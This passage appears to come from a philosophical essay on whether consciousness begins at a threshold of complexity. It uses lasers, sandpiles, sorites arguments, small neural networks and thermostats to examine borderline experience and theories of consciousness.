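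Turing called the pile and his comparison between the mind and an onion "recitations tending to produce belief", and did not claim that they were convincing arguments. In the onion comparison, when we can explain a mental operation mechanically, we say that it isn't the real mind and strip it off like a skin. If we keep going, we may reach the real mind or a last skin with nothing inside. The objection from addition in effect depends on there being something inside, at least where feeling is concerned, and the onion comparison doesn't settle whether there is.

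### The laser

A laser also depends on multiplication. Its power source adds energy to the atoms of a material between two mirrors. Light passing through the material makes those atoms release more light, in step with the light already there. On each round trip between the mirrors, the light gains some strength from the atoms and loses some through the mirrors and elsewhere.

Suppose the light loses 5% per round trip. If the atoms amplify it by 3%, each trip multiplies the light by 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.98, and it fades. If they amplify it by 6%, the factor is about 1.007, and the light builds up until the atoms can't supply any more. As in the pile, loss opposes growth, and the threshold is the amplification at which gain and loss balance, about 5.3%.

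Below the threshold, the material still glows, but its light waves travel in all directions and out of step. Above it, the laser produces a narrow beam of waves in step. The laser is a better comparison than the aircraft in one way, because a new kind of order appears at the threshold. Someone who thinks experience depends on organisation could hope for something similar in a brain.

The comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to argue that thermostats are conscious. In *What is Consciousness?*, the blogger Wyrd Smythe points out that only some materials can lase, though those can do so very weakly, like a laser pointer with nearly dead batteries. He is writing about human consciousness, which he associates with self-reflection and curiosity. He thinks it requires structure, information and integration, but that these aren't enough.

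*Laser Light Shining Bright* adds that a computer simulation of a laser emits no laser light, only numbers that describe it. A circuit of thermostats could produce the same numbers without emitting any light. If experience is like laser light in this respect, there could be a real threshold that no number of thermostats would cross, because they are made of the wrong material.

A commenter called SelfAwarePatterns replied that a brain doesn't send out anything like a laser beam, but receives signals and sends signals to muscles and organs. He asked which of those outputs a computer could not reproduce. Smythe admitted that he had only a vague answer, but said he was concerned with the process, not the outputs. He also admitted that a simulation of a bridge gives the right figures for the stresses in a real one, and that he could see the question of consciousness going either way.

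SelfAwarePatterns is right about the signals, but that does not settle whether experience comes with the signals or with the physical process that produces them. The laser helps to show what each side believes, without giving a reason to prefer either.

### The sandpile

A sandpile, unlike the aircraft or the laser, grows by adding parts. Murphy (2026), in *A Physicist on Consciousness and Emergence*, discusses an argument by the physicist James Trefil. As someone adds sand, the web of forces between the grains becomes more complex, until one more grain sets off an avalanche. If this takes a million grains, Trefil says, "you don't get one-millionth of an avalanche in a single grain of sand." He thinks a collection of neurons built up one at a time would go through a series of sudden jumps, each producing a new kind of property, and that consciousness and intelligence would appear at the higher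 levels.

Trefil's first point answers the part-to-whole reading in the same way as the example of a living cat made of lifeless atoms. But a simple model of a sandpile shows that the total number of grains has little to do with when the sand topples. Each square of a checkerboard holds up to three grains. When a fourth arrives, the square topples and passes one grain to each of its neighbours, which may then topple as well.

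A board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with two grains on each holds two million grains, and adding one more only raises a square from two to three. If every square starts with three grains, one more near the middle sets off an avalanche across the whole board. Four grains on one square are enough for the smallest avalanche. The effect of adding a grain therefore depends much more on how the grains are already arranged than on how many there are. Murphy similarly argues that building a brain takes more than repeatedly adding neurons, because neurons are complex in themselves and have chemistry and many connections.

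In 1992, physicists at the University of Oslo dropped grains of rice one at a time onto piles between glass plates and filmed the avalanches. The piles of long grains behaved much like the physicist Per Bak's simplified sandpile, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fundamental Theory to Model the Mind* (2014). In 1999 Bak proposed that the brain works similarly. According to WashU's *Functioning brain follows famous sand pile model*, he proposed that electrical avalanches hold the brain at a critical point where it processes information best, just as many small slides keep a sandpile stable. Experiments on brain tissue processing sensory input support the model, and Quanta Magazine reports evidence of critical behaviour from slices of cortex and brain scans.

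This evidence does not support Trefil's series of jumps. Bak's avalanches are bursts of activity that happen repeatedly in a brain with roughly the same number of cells, whereas each of Trefil's jumps would happen once, as a brain grew or evolved. The experiments also measure electrical activity, so finding that a brain is at a critical point would not show whether this has anything to do with experience.

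Murphy's distinction between two kinds of emergence raises a further difficulty. In the first kind, a property is surprising only because we can't do the calculation. Avalanches, flight, chain reactions and laser beams are examples. Someone with complete knowledge of the parts and enough calculating power, whom Trefil calls a "Divine Calculator", could predict when each would begin. In the second, stronger kind, even this calculator couldn't derive the property from the parts. The philosopher Mark Bedau, whom Murphy quotes, calls this kind "uncomfortably like magic".

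If experience emerges in the first way, the explanatory gap comes from our ignorance, and the aircraft is a fair comparison. If it emerges in the second way, the comparison fails, because even the calculator couldn't work out from the parts when experience should appear. Defenders of the threshold reply usually want the first kind of emergence, but they have to argue that experience is of that kind, and more examples from physics won't show it.

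A pile of sand can also illustrate the idea that there is no exact threshold. The slides *Consciousness as a Pile of Sand* use the sorites argument, in which any sharp line between a pile and a non-pile is arbitrary, and extend the point to life and consciousness. This does not conflict with Trefil's argument, because an avalanche is an event that a camera can record, whereas "pile" is a word that people have never defined exactly. If experience begins the way an avalanche does, one particular neuron was the last one needed, even if nobody ever finds out which.

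## Adding one component at a time

It is hard to believe that a single neuron could make the difference between a brain that feels something and one that feels nothing. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and people lose some without noticing. The step-by-step reading of the objection from addition relies on the same intuition about switches. The argument is harder to reject if the series starts with zero units instead of one, since nobody disputes that zero units have no experience. The second premise is still that, for every n, if a system of n units has no experience, neither does a system of n + 1 units. Panpsychists could reject the first premise of the earlier version, but now they have to reject the second, at the step from zero units to one.

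### The same argument in reverse

A person can also start with a human brain and remove one neuron at a time:

1. A brain of 86 billion neurons has experience.
2. For every n above 1, if a brain of n neurons has experience, a brain of n − 1 neurons has it too.
3. Therefore a single neuron has experience.

If losing one neuron never ends experience, then removing neurons until none are left "proves" that an empty skull has experience. The second premise of both arguments is that a single unit can't make the difference between a system without experience and one with it. Anyone who thinks that people feel something and that empty skulls feel nothing has to reject that claim for neurons.

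A defender of the objection could answer that thermostats differ from neurons. They may, but then the second premise is true of thermostats because of some property they have, not because each step is small.

Either argument also needs a rule for which unit to add next. The same number of neurons can form many different networks, so experience might begin at 3 billion neurons if they are added in one order and at 30 billion if they are added in another.

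### Possible places for the line

According to the threshold reply, small systems have no experience and some large ones do, so the second premise must be false somewhere. In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), Schwitzgebel divides the possible views into four: nothing has experience, everything has it, there is a sharp boundary between the systems that have it and those that don't, or the boundary is vague. The sorites argument fails on every view except the first.

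Even if everything has experience, a panpsychist still has to say which combinations of things have experiences of their own. One option is to say that every group does, even if its members are unconnected. Ten switches would then form 1,023 conscious groups, counting each single switch as a group, and each switch would belong to 512 of them. Schwitzgebel estimates that each of the 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe would belong to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. He expects most panpsychists to prefer to say that only some groups are conscious, and then they need a boundary between those groups and the rest.

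### A sharp line

Experience might begin suddenly, as when cooling water stays liquid until it freezes at 0°C. Schwitzgebel replies that even freezing takes time and passes through intermediate states. Someone who thinks there can never be a state between having experience and lacking it, even for a millisecond, therefore needs a sharper boundary than the one between water and ice.

He also points out that many properties of water change together when it freezes. For example, a person can rest a coin on ice or cut a block out of it. Waking up is a sudden change of this kind, but it doesn't mark the beginning of experience, because people have experiences when they dream. People pass through intermediate states as they come out of anaesthesia, and the abilities of animals form roughly a continuum. If experience began suddenly while almost nothing else changed, it would make little difference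 to what a creature does, and the usual evidence for experience wouldn't show when it began.

This is a good argument against the claim that the boundary is always perfectly sharp. Sudden changes may still be typical, as Schwitzgebel agrees.

Chalmers has a different objection, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen quotes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). If vivid experience could vanish with a tiny change to the brain, the laws of nature would contain "brute discontinuities" found nowhere else. Mogensen describes a model by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) that tries to answer this:

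dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is how vivid a person's experience is, and L represents the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. The equation contains no jumps. H comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero, which is always true at H = 0. If L is at least −0.25, there is also a stable resting point at

H = √((1 + √(1 + 4L))/2)

As L falls to −0.25, this resting point falls to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the resting point disappears and H drops to zero. But a system that starts without experience stays at zero until L rises to 0, when the slightest disturbance sends H up to 1. Between these two values of L, two systems with the same number of active neurons could differ in whether they had experience, depending on their past.

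Unlike the aircraft example, the model shows that a smooth law can produce a sudden loss. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think the vividness of experience follows this equation. He adds that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls.

Another possibility is that the line is sharp but the first experience is tiny. Schwitzgebel compares this to owning a single penny, which is almost nothing but definitely more than nothing. It is hard to find a creature with so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. Anyone looking for the simplest possible experience ends up with something like a thermostat, as Chalmers did.

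### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that even a word like "bald" has an exact boundary, where one hair separates the bald from the rest, though nobody can know where it is. If the same is true of experience, the second premise of the sorites is false for one value of n, and it seems true because nobody could ever identify that value.

An unknowable line would matter more for experience than for baldness. Someone who has counted a man's hairs knows everything important about his baldness, even if they don't know whether the word "bald" applies to him. But if the line for experience is unknowable, we might be unable to tell whether an animal can suffer.

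Mogensen uses the example of writing in pencil to show how something vivid could disappear in one small step. A person repeatedly writes that Teru is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time. The writing becomes fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright. Eventually, one slight reduction in pressure leaves no sentence on the page to describe them.

His target is Chalmers's argument about Dave, who is watching a basketball game. Someone replaces Dave's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same work, until his whole brain is silicon. If the resulting robot feels nothing, Dave's experience either stopped suddenly or faded along the way. If it faded, at some stage he saw a tepid pink but sincerely reported a bright red. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the robot must be conscious too.

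Mogensen compares Dave's experience to the pencil mark, and the colours he sees to what the sentence describes. The experience can therefore deteriorate without the colours looking any paler. This answers the objection that a vivid experience could not vanish in one small step, although it is hard to say what the deterioration would be like if Dave could never notice it.

### How a boundary can be vague

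People who think experience has borderline cases can reject the second premise without choosing an exact number. Suppose, for illustration, that it would be reasonable to draw the line at four, five or six units, and that nothing favours any one of them.

| Units | Line at 4 | Line at 5 | Line at 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no experience | no experience | no experience | definitely none |
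| 4 | experience | no experience | no experience | borderline |
| 5 | experience | experience | no experience | borderline |
| 6 | experience | experience | experience | definitely some |

Wherever someone draws the line, experience begins at some step, so the second premise is false in every column, even though the step differs between columns. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism. Some versions also allow degrees of truth, so "this system has experience" would be one-third true for four units and two-thirds true for five.

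Mogensen applies the same approach to Dave. Halfway through the replacements, it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that Dave still has his original vivid experience. But at every stage he definitely has no other experience, so he never sees pink and calls it red.

Schwitzgebel accepts borderline experience mainly because most scientific theories connect experience to something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is widely available to systems such as memory, speech and planning. But the theory supports no exact answer about how many systems must be able to use the information, or for how long. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel suggests that a piece of information could reach some systems and not others, which would be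 an in-between case.

He offers ordinary perception as a possible example. If a picture appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, most people consciously see it. At 30 milliseconds they usually don't, although it may affect what they do later. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether anything appeared, and perhaps there is sometimes no definite answer to whether they consciously saw it.

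The number of conscious subjects could be vague as well. If someone joined two brain-like circuits one wire at a time, it might be unclear when two subjects became one. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number.

### Arguments that experience cannot be borderline

Many philosophers think of experience as a light inside a creature. A dim light is still on, and it seems impossible to imagine a light that is neither on nor off.

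The philosopher Michael Antony develops this intuition in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). According to Schwitzgebel, Antony thinks that a person who understands a vague concept must be able to imagine a series of cases in which something changes gradually. The number of hairs can play this role for baldness, but Antony finds nothing that can play it for experience. Having a point of view doesn't qualify because it already implies having experience. The structure of a brain does change gradually, but our concept of experience doesn't include anything about brains, and people who disagree about whether experience is physical can share that concept.

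The threshold reply would be in trouble if our concept of consciousness were sharp. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if the concept is sharp and correct, common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false, because they connect experience to complex physical or functional properties, which have vague boundaries.

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) finds a gap in Antony's argument. Someone might think the concept of experience requires conscious beings to be complex. Complexity would then supply the gradual series that Antony says is missing.

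Simon's own argument starts from the idea that a borderline case must have a description that shows why it is borderline. For example, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches may be a borderline case of "tall" among average European men, and his height shows why. Simon thinks that for any physical description of a system, such as the complete wiring of a million thermostats, we can conceive of a zombie that fits it exactly and feels nothing. The description therefore can't show that the system is a borderline case of experience. A description of how things feel to the system can't show this either, because if things feel any way at all to it, it already has experience. Simon concludes that experience has no borderline cases.

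His argument is only as strong as his rule about descriptions. He regards the argument's conclusion about experience as a discovery that the rule makes possible, but an opponent could regard experience as a counterexample to the rule. The rule works well for height and colour, but people can explain those in a way that nobody can yet explain experience.

Michael Tye once defended the idea of borderline experience, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In a book published that year, Tye argued that experience can't be vague, though he accepted that the brain's organisation is vague. He proposed that the smallest pieces of matter all have a simple, sharp feature called consciousness*, which has no content. Some arrangements pass this feature on to the whole, much as the elegance of each act may make a whole play elegant. On his view, human experience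 arises when consciousness* passes to states that represent the world and are ready to guide action.

Reviewing Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher David Papineau replies that the vagueness returns when the parts pass on consciousness*. Tye admits that it can be unclear whether parts have the right arrangement, so a sharp rule for when they pass it on would be as arbitrary as an exact number of neurons. This seems a decisive objection to Tye's solution, unless he can explain why an arbitrary line is acceptable there and nowhere else.

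### Why borderline experience is impossible to imagine

Schwitzgebel accepts that nobody can imagine what a borderline experience is like, but he thinks it is incoherent to ask anyone to do so. If there were definitely something it was like, the case would not be borderline. He compares the request to looking for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. Anyone looking through it would see no borderline cases, even if some existed.

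Nagel thought people imagine an experience from the inside by putting themselves into a similar state. Papineau adds that if someone tried this with a borderline experience, the attempt would be only borderline successful.

We can also be wrong about whether a concept has sharp boundaries. People in 1500 might have thought that metals ranged gradually from lead to gold, and that everything was either alive or not. Scientists later found that each element has a definite number of protons, and they discovered viruses, which many people regard as borderline alive. We could be making a similar mistake in feeling certain that experience is either present or absent.

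These replies remove the main objection to borderline experience. The case for it still depends on Schwitzgebel's assumption that experience comes from, or is identical to, some graded natural process. A dualist who rejects that assumption can maintain that there is a sharp line between having experience and lacking it.

A large, complex system might also be an unclear case. Suppose thermostats copied a whole human brain, connection by connection. It might be unclear whether "experience" refers to the brain's organisation or to something about living cells. According to Schwitzgebel, Papineau thinks this sort of question may have no answer, just as the meaning of an old word for whale oil might not settle whether the word applies to a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Schwitzgebel disagrees because he thinks "experience" refers to one obvious property that all our experiences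 share.

### Degrees and levels of consciousness

A faint experience differs from a borderline case of experience. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee illustrates the difference with mass. Some things have more mass than others, but everything either definitely has mass or definitely has none. Conversely, one thing can't be more of a tree than another, but a large shrub can be a borderline tree.

| Property | Comes in degrees | Has borderline cases |
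|---|---|---|
| Having mass | yes | no |
| Being a tree | no | yes |
| Being bald | yes | yes |
| Being exactly 4 | no | no |

Simon allows that experience, like mass, can vary in degree, because it can be more or less intense. Peter Carruthers treats experience more like being a tree, which doesn't come in degrees. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he says it makes no sense to call an animal's mental states phenomenally conscious to some degree. But Mogensen reports that Carruthers has also argued that there may be no definite answer about whether a particular animal has experience.

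Doctors and researchers often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma near the bottom and normal wakefulness at the top. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised this idea in 2016. Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) quotes Hohwy as saying that people are always either conscious or not, and that conscious people differ in how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. Doctors could ask whether a patient with a brain injury is conscious of a relative's voice or only of unintelligible noise, instead of asking how conscious the patient is.

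Brette similarly objects to measuring consciousness with a single number, because dreaming, being awake and being self-conscious differ in kind. In *What is a global state of consciousness?*, McKilliam suggests that such states determine which of a creature's capacities for consciousness are available at the time, and are not experiences themselves.

Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees. To the objection that consciousness varies along many dimensions, Lee replies that size and health do too, yet some things are larger or healthier than others. That is right, but it leaves some comparisons without an answer. If one patient hears clearly and forgets everything, while another hears poorly and remembers, there may be no fact about which is more conscious.

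Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works like "wet", which applies to anything with even a little moisture. If so, a creature with the faintest experience is conscious, even if other creatures have much more. There could still be a threshold, because the amount of experience could stay at exactly zero until a system becomes complex enough, and then increase.

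### A wheel that skips along the runway

The aircraft described earlier is clearly rolling at 5 metres per second and can clearly fly at 40. At 26, its wheels carry only 6 kg, so a small bump could lift it for a moment, and it might travel 50 metres with a wheel touching the runway every few metres. During that stretch, there may be no definite answer about whether it is flying.

A critic can't refute the threshold reply by asking for the exact number of units at which experience begins. Aircraft fly even though nobody can name the exact point at which one skipping along the runway starts to fly. A defender can say that experience is definitely absent below some range of complexity, may be borderline within it, and is definitely present in some systems above it.

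Engineers can measure the weight on each wheel and the wheel's height above the ground throughout the skip. After that, the only open question is how to use the word "flying". For a snail that might be borderline conscious, nobody knows which measurements would leave open only how to use the word "conscious", and Simon would say that no physical measurements could.

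## Very small systems that meet the conditions of large theories

The two thermostats that stored a bit did so by warming each other's sensors, so signals ran between them in both directions. Some neuroscientists think that two-way signals between earlier and later stages of vision make a person conscious of what they see. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, mention experiments in which suppressing these signals ended conscious perception. But if such signals were enough for experience, two neurons connected in both directions would have it, and so would the pair of thermostats.

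Herzog and colleagues make what they call the small network argument. They take a feature that a leading theory connects with consciousness and find a tiny network that has it. They argue that nobody would want to call that network conscious, so the theory is incomplete.

| Feature connected with consciousness | A small network that has it | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in both directions | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
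| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as a sensor neuron and a neuron that switches the heater | 2 |
| Neurons firing in step | Three interconnected neurons | 3 |
| Competition with one winner, which feedback then sustains | Three input neurons, three competitors and one neuron that controls vigilance | 7 |
| A cluster with many possible states, loosely connected to the rest | Three groups of three, with weak links between groups | 9 |

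These small systems are awkward for the threshold reply. People who say that experience depends on organisation often rely on a scientific theory to specify which organisation matters. If a handful of units can have that organisation, the theory's threshold is low enough that a few thermostats could meet it.

The experiments on vision suggest that a brain needs signals in both directions to see consciously. This may still be right, because the two-neuron example is meant to show only that such signals are not sufficient. Herzog and colleagues think most of the features in the table are likewise necessary for consciousness, but that something has to be added to them.

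### A workspace made of four neurons

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, apply the argument to global workspace theory. In the simplest version of that theory, the outer neurons of a network compete, and the winner enters a central workspace, which broadcasts it to the whole network. Doerig and colleagues say that two outer neurons and a small workspace would meet these conditions.

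A person could build such a network as follows:

1. Take two outer neurons. One sends a signal equal to the strength of the light, and the other sends a signal equal to the strength of the sound.
2. Add two workspace neurons, X for light and Y for sound. The light signal adds to X's total and subtracts from Y's, and the sound signal does the opposite. This makes them compete.
3. Let an active workspace neuron add 2 to its own next total and subtract 2 from the other's. A workspace neuron is active whenever its total is above zero.
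4. Run wires from the workspace back to the outer neurons, so that X halves the sound signal while it is active, and Y halves the light signal. This is the broadcast.

| Tick | Light | Sound | X's total | Y's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | X becomes active |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | X stays active |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | X stays active |
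| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | Y takes over |

The light wins at the first tick, and X stays active after the light has gone. At the third tick, a sound of strength 3 does not displace it. The same sound would have won without the wires back to the outer neurons, so the broadcast changes what the network does.

Supporters of the theory do not usually call a network like this conscious. They could object that in people the broadcast reaches memory, planning and speech. But a fifth neuron could store the last winner and a sixth could sound a buzzer, giving the network a crude memory and a crude way of reporting. The theory does not specify how good the memory or the reports have to be.

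### Trivial realisations

The philosopher Henry Shevlin makes a related argument in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. It runs:

1. According to some theory, any system with a certain mechanism has conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system with that mechanism.
3. That simple system is not conscious.
4. Therefore the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory is false.

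Shevlin uses "simple" to mean easy to build and limited in what it can do, however many parts the system has. His main example concerns higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious if and only if the system has a thought about that state. A computer scientist could connect a video camera to a processor that builds a model of the room, then add a monitoring unit that records which state the processor is in. The camera and processor might contain millions of components, so a rule that consciousness requires more than ten units, or more than a million, would not exclude the device.

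Herzog and colleagues also make a stronger claim than Shevlin, since they say that the small networks exist. Shevlin thinks trivially simple systems could probably meet the conditions of most leading theories, but he admits that some theories are too vague to be sure. He therefore asks what a theory's supporter should say if someone did build such a system.

### Accepting that the tiny system is conscious

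One answer is that the small network has a very simple experience. Supporters of integrated information theory accept this for two neurons connected in both directions.

Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if someone connected two conscious networks of three neurons each. They might become one subject or remain two, or new groups of neurons might become subjects. Doerig and colleagues add that a human brain has more than ten billion neurons, so it may contain billions of conscious subsystems. A supporter of a theory that counts such small networks as conscious has to explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness.

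With masked images, researchers can compare a person's brain activity when they consciously see the image and when they don't. Nobody can get such evidence from four neurons, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that any rule about which tiny networks are conscious will be arbitrary.

That is a fair objection to claiming confidently that the network is conscious, but it applies equally to a confident denial. The small network argument assumes that the network is not conscious, and no experiment supports that assumption either. Shevlin defends it by arguing that a theory of consciousness should, as far as possible, organise the judgements people already make. But those judgements developed through dealing with people and animals, so they may not be reliable for a network of four neurons.

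### Adding further conditions

Another answer is that the theory omits a necessary condition that the small system doesn't meet. Herzog and colleagues consider two popular candidates, attention and cognition. They think a small network could have attention if it received one extra input from a second group of neurons. Cognition doesn't seem to be the missing condition either, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people and presumably isn't conscious.

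Michel and Lau's *Higher-order theories do just fine* defends a more demanding theory, in which a mechanism in the brain monitors the brain's perception. The mechanism has to distinguish activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain produced itself, as in imagination. It must also separate meaningful signals from noise and send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They say no small network could do all this.

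Michel and Lau are probably right, but mainly because of their last condition, which requires a system to reason about whatever comes up. Four neurons could compare a signal with a copy of the network's own output, or ignore signals below a certain strength, but they could not reason in this general way. Doerig and colleagues warn that an added condition of this kind may explain more about consciousness than the mechanism it was supposed to support. In that case, Michel and Lau's theory would be mainly about reasoning, and they would need to show that creatures with little general reasoning, perhaps including fish, have no experience.

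Shevlin suggests judging a system as a whole by broad abilities such as general intelligence. His camera and monitoring unit would not meet this standard. But he built the standard from the features that separate humans and many animals from simple robots, so it can't also be evidence that simple robots feel nothing. He also admits that the standard does not explain why some states of an intelligent creature are conscious and others are not.

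A supporter could also limit the theory to humans and say that they are conscious partly because of something the simple device lacks. Shevlin points out that the theory would then be incomplete even for humans, since it would leave out that extra thing.

### Adding a minimum size

Requiring more neurons may not solve the problem. Herzog and colleagues imagine a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours on the left and right. They see no obvious reason to think this line more capable of consciousness than a line of three, even though its signals run in both directions. Doerig and colleagues point out that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, together they behave just like one.

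The four-neuron workspace can also be enlarged by replacing each neuron with ten million identical copies and adjusting the strength of the connections to match. The new network has forty million neurons and responds to lights and sounds exactly as the original did. A minimum of ten million neurons for consciousness would exclude the original network and admit the larger one, although nothing that made the original seem unconscious has changed. Such a minimum is ad hoc, because its only purpose is to exclude an embarrassing case, and it doesn't do that reliably.

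A defender of the size requirement could count only the neurons a network needs for what it does, which would exclude the copies. The requirement would then be about what the network does, with size as a rough sign of it. The defender would still have to say what a conscious network does that a small one can't.

Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite had a principled minimum size. He calculated how many layers it needed to sustain a chain reaction by measuring how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles, rather than choosing a number to exclude those piles.

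The nine-neuron network in the table suggests how something similar might work for consciousness. In the formal model of it, p bits describe the state of each neuron, so each neuron has 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. The total is

100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ)

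which is always less than 200 milliseconds. On paper, three neurons can therefore settle on one of as many states as anyone likes in a fifth of a second.

Real neurons could not keep voting this way, because the eighth vote would last less than 0.8 milliseconds and a single nerve impulse takes about one millisecond. Suppose experience required a group of neurons to settle on one of a million states, which takes about twenty bits, in a fifth of a second. Three real neurons voting this way would fail. The minimum size of the group would then follow from the number of states required and the speed of neurons. That minimum would be principled if separate evidence, perhaps from comparing conscious and unconscious perception in people, showed that experience needs a million states rather than four.

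### Recent verdicts on the thermostat

Writers on consciousness still use the thermostat as a test case. Shevlin co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the 2026 paper whose scores for a human and a fly appeared earlier, with thirteen other researchers. Its 37 indicators of consciousness cover behaviour (nine), computation (seven), the physical pattern of causes (seven), the workings of an organism (six) and the organism's dealings with its surroundings (eight). The paper charitably grants a thermostat two of them, responses that suit the situation and a kind of self-regulation. The resulting probability that the thermostat is conscious rounds to 0.000.

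The calculation weights each of the five levels at 0.2. It assumes that a system with the organisation that matters at one level has an 80% chance of having it at the next, coarser level, and that a system without it has a 20% chance. The thermostat's score stays at 0.000 whether the most weight goes to behaviour and computation or to organisms and their surroundings, because the evidence for it is weak at every level.

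The paper uses its own choice of indicator readings and presents the result as a check on its method. A method that gave a thermostat a high score or a human a low score would look broken. Passing the check therefore supports the method, but it is not a discovery about thermostats.

The method also counts the indicators at each level as separate pieces of evidence. If each missing indicator halved the odds, for example, the seven missing computational indicators would divide them by 128. But a thermostat lacks a model of the world, a model of itself and a way to monitor its own thinking all for the same reason, that there is so little inside it. If very simple experiences exist, the systems that have them presumably lack these things too, so their absence is weak evidence against such experiences. The paper warns that values suited to humans may not suit very different systems.

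Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, uses no count of indicators. Khadangi asks whether one physical process has to live with the consequences of its own choices, and sets four conditions:

- The process continues through an unbroken chain of physical causes.
- It settles for itself which of several possible paths it takes.
- What it settles changes the conditions in which it later settles something else.
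- Those consequences belong to that process, and no copy can take them over.

Khadangi argues that anything that meets these conditions is a candidate for being a subject. He also conjectures, more boldly, that meeting them is necessary and sufficient for a minimal kind of experience.

On his account, a conventional thermostat does not meet all four conditions for experience because its switching need not change the mechanism that produces its later switching. Someone could replace it with an equivalent thermostat without interrupting any internal history. He refuses to require a minimum level of complexity just to exclude simple systems, and accepts that a bacterium or an engineered controller might have minimal experience if it met all four conditions.

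This is more consistent than adding a cut-off, but it may not exclude every thermostat. When a thermostat turns on the heater, it changes the temperature it will later respond to. If the process includes both the room and the device, its past switching affects its future switching. The pair of thermostats that stores a bit is even harder to exclude, because its present state depends on its past and affects how it responds next. If Khadangi's bolder conjecture is correct, small changes in wiring might be enough to produce a subject.

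In *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, Le (2017; current version 2026) states that complexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Le conjectures that a system has experience if and only if it depends on a quantity that cannot exist. A thermostat only has to detect whether the room is above or below a set temperature, and its readings always determine that. It therefore doesn't depend on such a quantity and, under Le's conjecture, has no experience.

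Le's example of a device that does lack something involves three dice. One possible set has these faces:

| Die | Faces | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9 | B, five times in nine |
| B | 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8 | C, five times in nine |
| C | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 | A, five times in nine |

A hypothetical device must give each of three dice, A, B and C, a single number, with the higher number going to whichever of any two dice wins more often. It keeps revising the numbers and passes them on only when they agree with every result. It will never finish, because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no set of numbers can fit all three results. Le predicts that this device would have the barest kind of experience, without memory, pleasure or pain.

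If three of the boxed thermostats described earlier were connected in a ring so that each turned the next one off, they would keep switching for ever. Le would still deny that they have experience, because each one only switches and none is searching for a number.

Le admits that every verdict in the paper depends on what a device requires, and that nobody has a general way to work this out from the device's physics. The link between missing quantities and experience is also a conjecture. The theory does show that someone can draw a definite line between two very simple machines without mentioning size, but so far there is no reason to think the line is in the right place.

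### Does a set point count morally?

Accepting that a tiny system is conscious also has moral consequences. Shevlin notes that people will happily say a simple robot learns or remembers, but once they call it conscious, many will feel they owe it something.

The blog post *Complexity is a cop-out* leans toward the view that preferences are what matter morally, and that experience as people usually conceive of it is an illusion. On this view, it is hard to dismiss a thermostat on the grounds that it feels nothing. It has a goal, the set point, and acts to achieve it, so leaving the windows open in winter might wrong it slightly.

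Most people would reply that a thermostat isn't complex enough to matter. According to the post, this could mean that complexity itself gives something moral importance, but then a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way, would matter more than a plain one. More plausibly, it means that some other property matters and only complex things have it. The real reason a thermostat doesn't matter would then be that it lacks this property, which the reply doesn't identify.

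A property shared by everyone we already care about is not necessarily what makes them matter. The post imagines Helmut, who grew up among blue-eyed people and ignores the welfare of the first brown-eyed person he meets because everyone he knew to matter had blue eyes. Chalmers similarly objected that complexity could matter to experience only because of something it makes possible.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks no single property is needed for consciousness. He compares "conscious" with "table". A flat rock on a beach isn't quite a table, but it becomes rather like one when people eat lunch on it. Similarly, everything resembles a conscious mind to some degree, though perhaps so slightly that we can ignore it. On this view, a thermostat counts for very little because it resembles the minds we care about in very few ways. Its simplicity is a fair reason to give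 it less weight, even without a threshold for consciousness.

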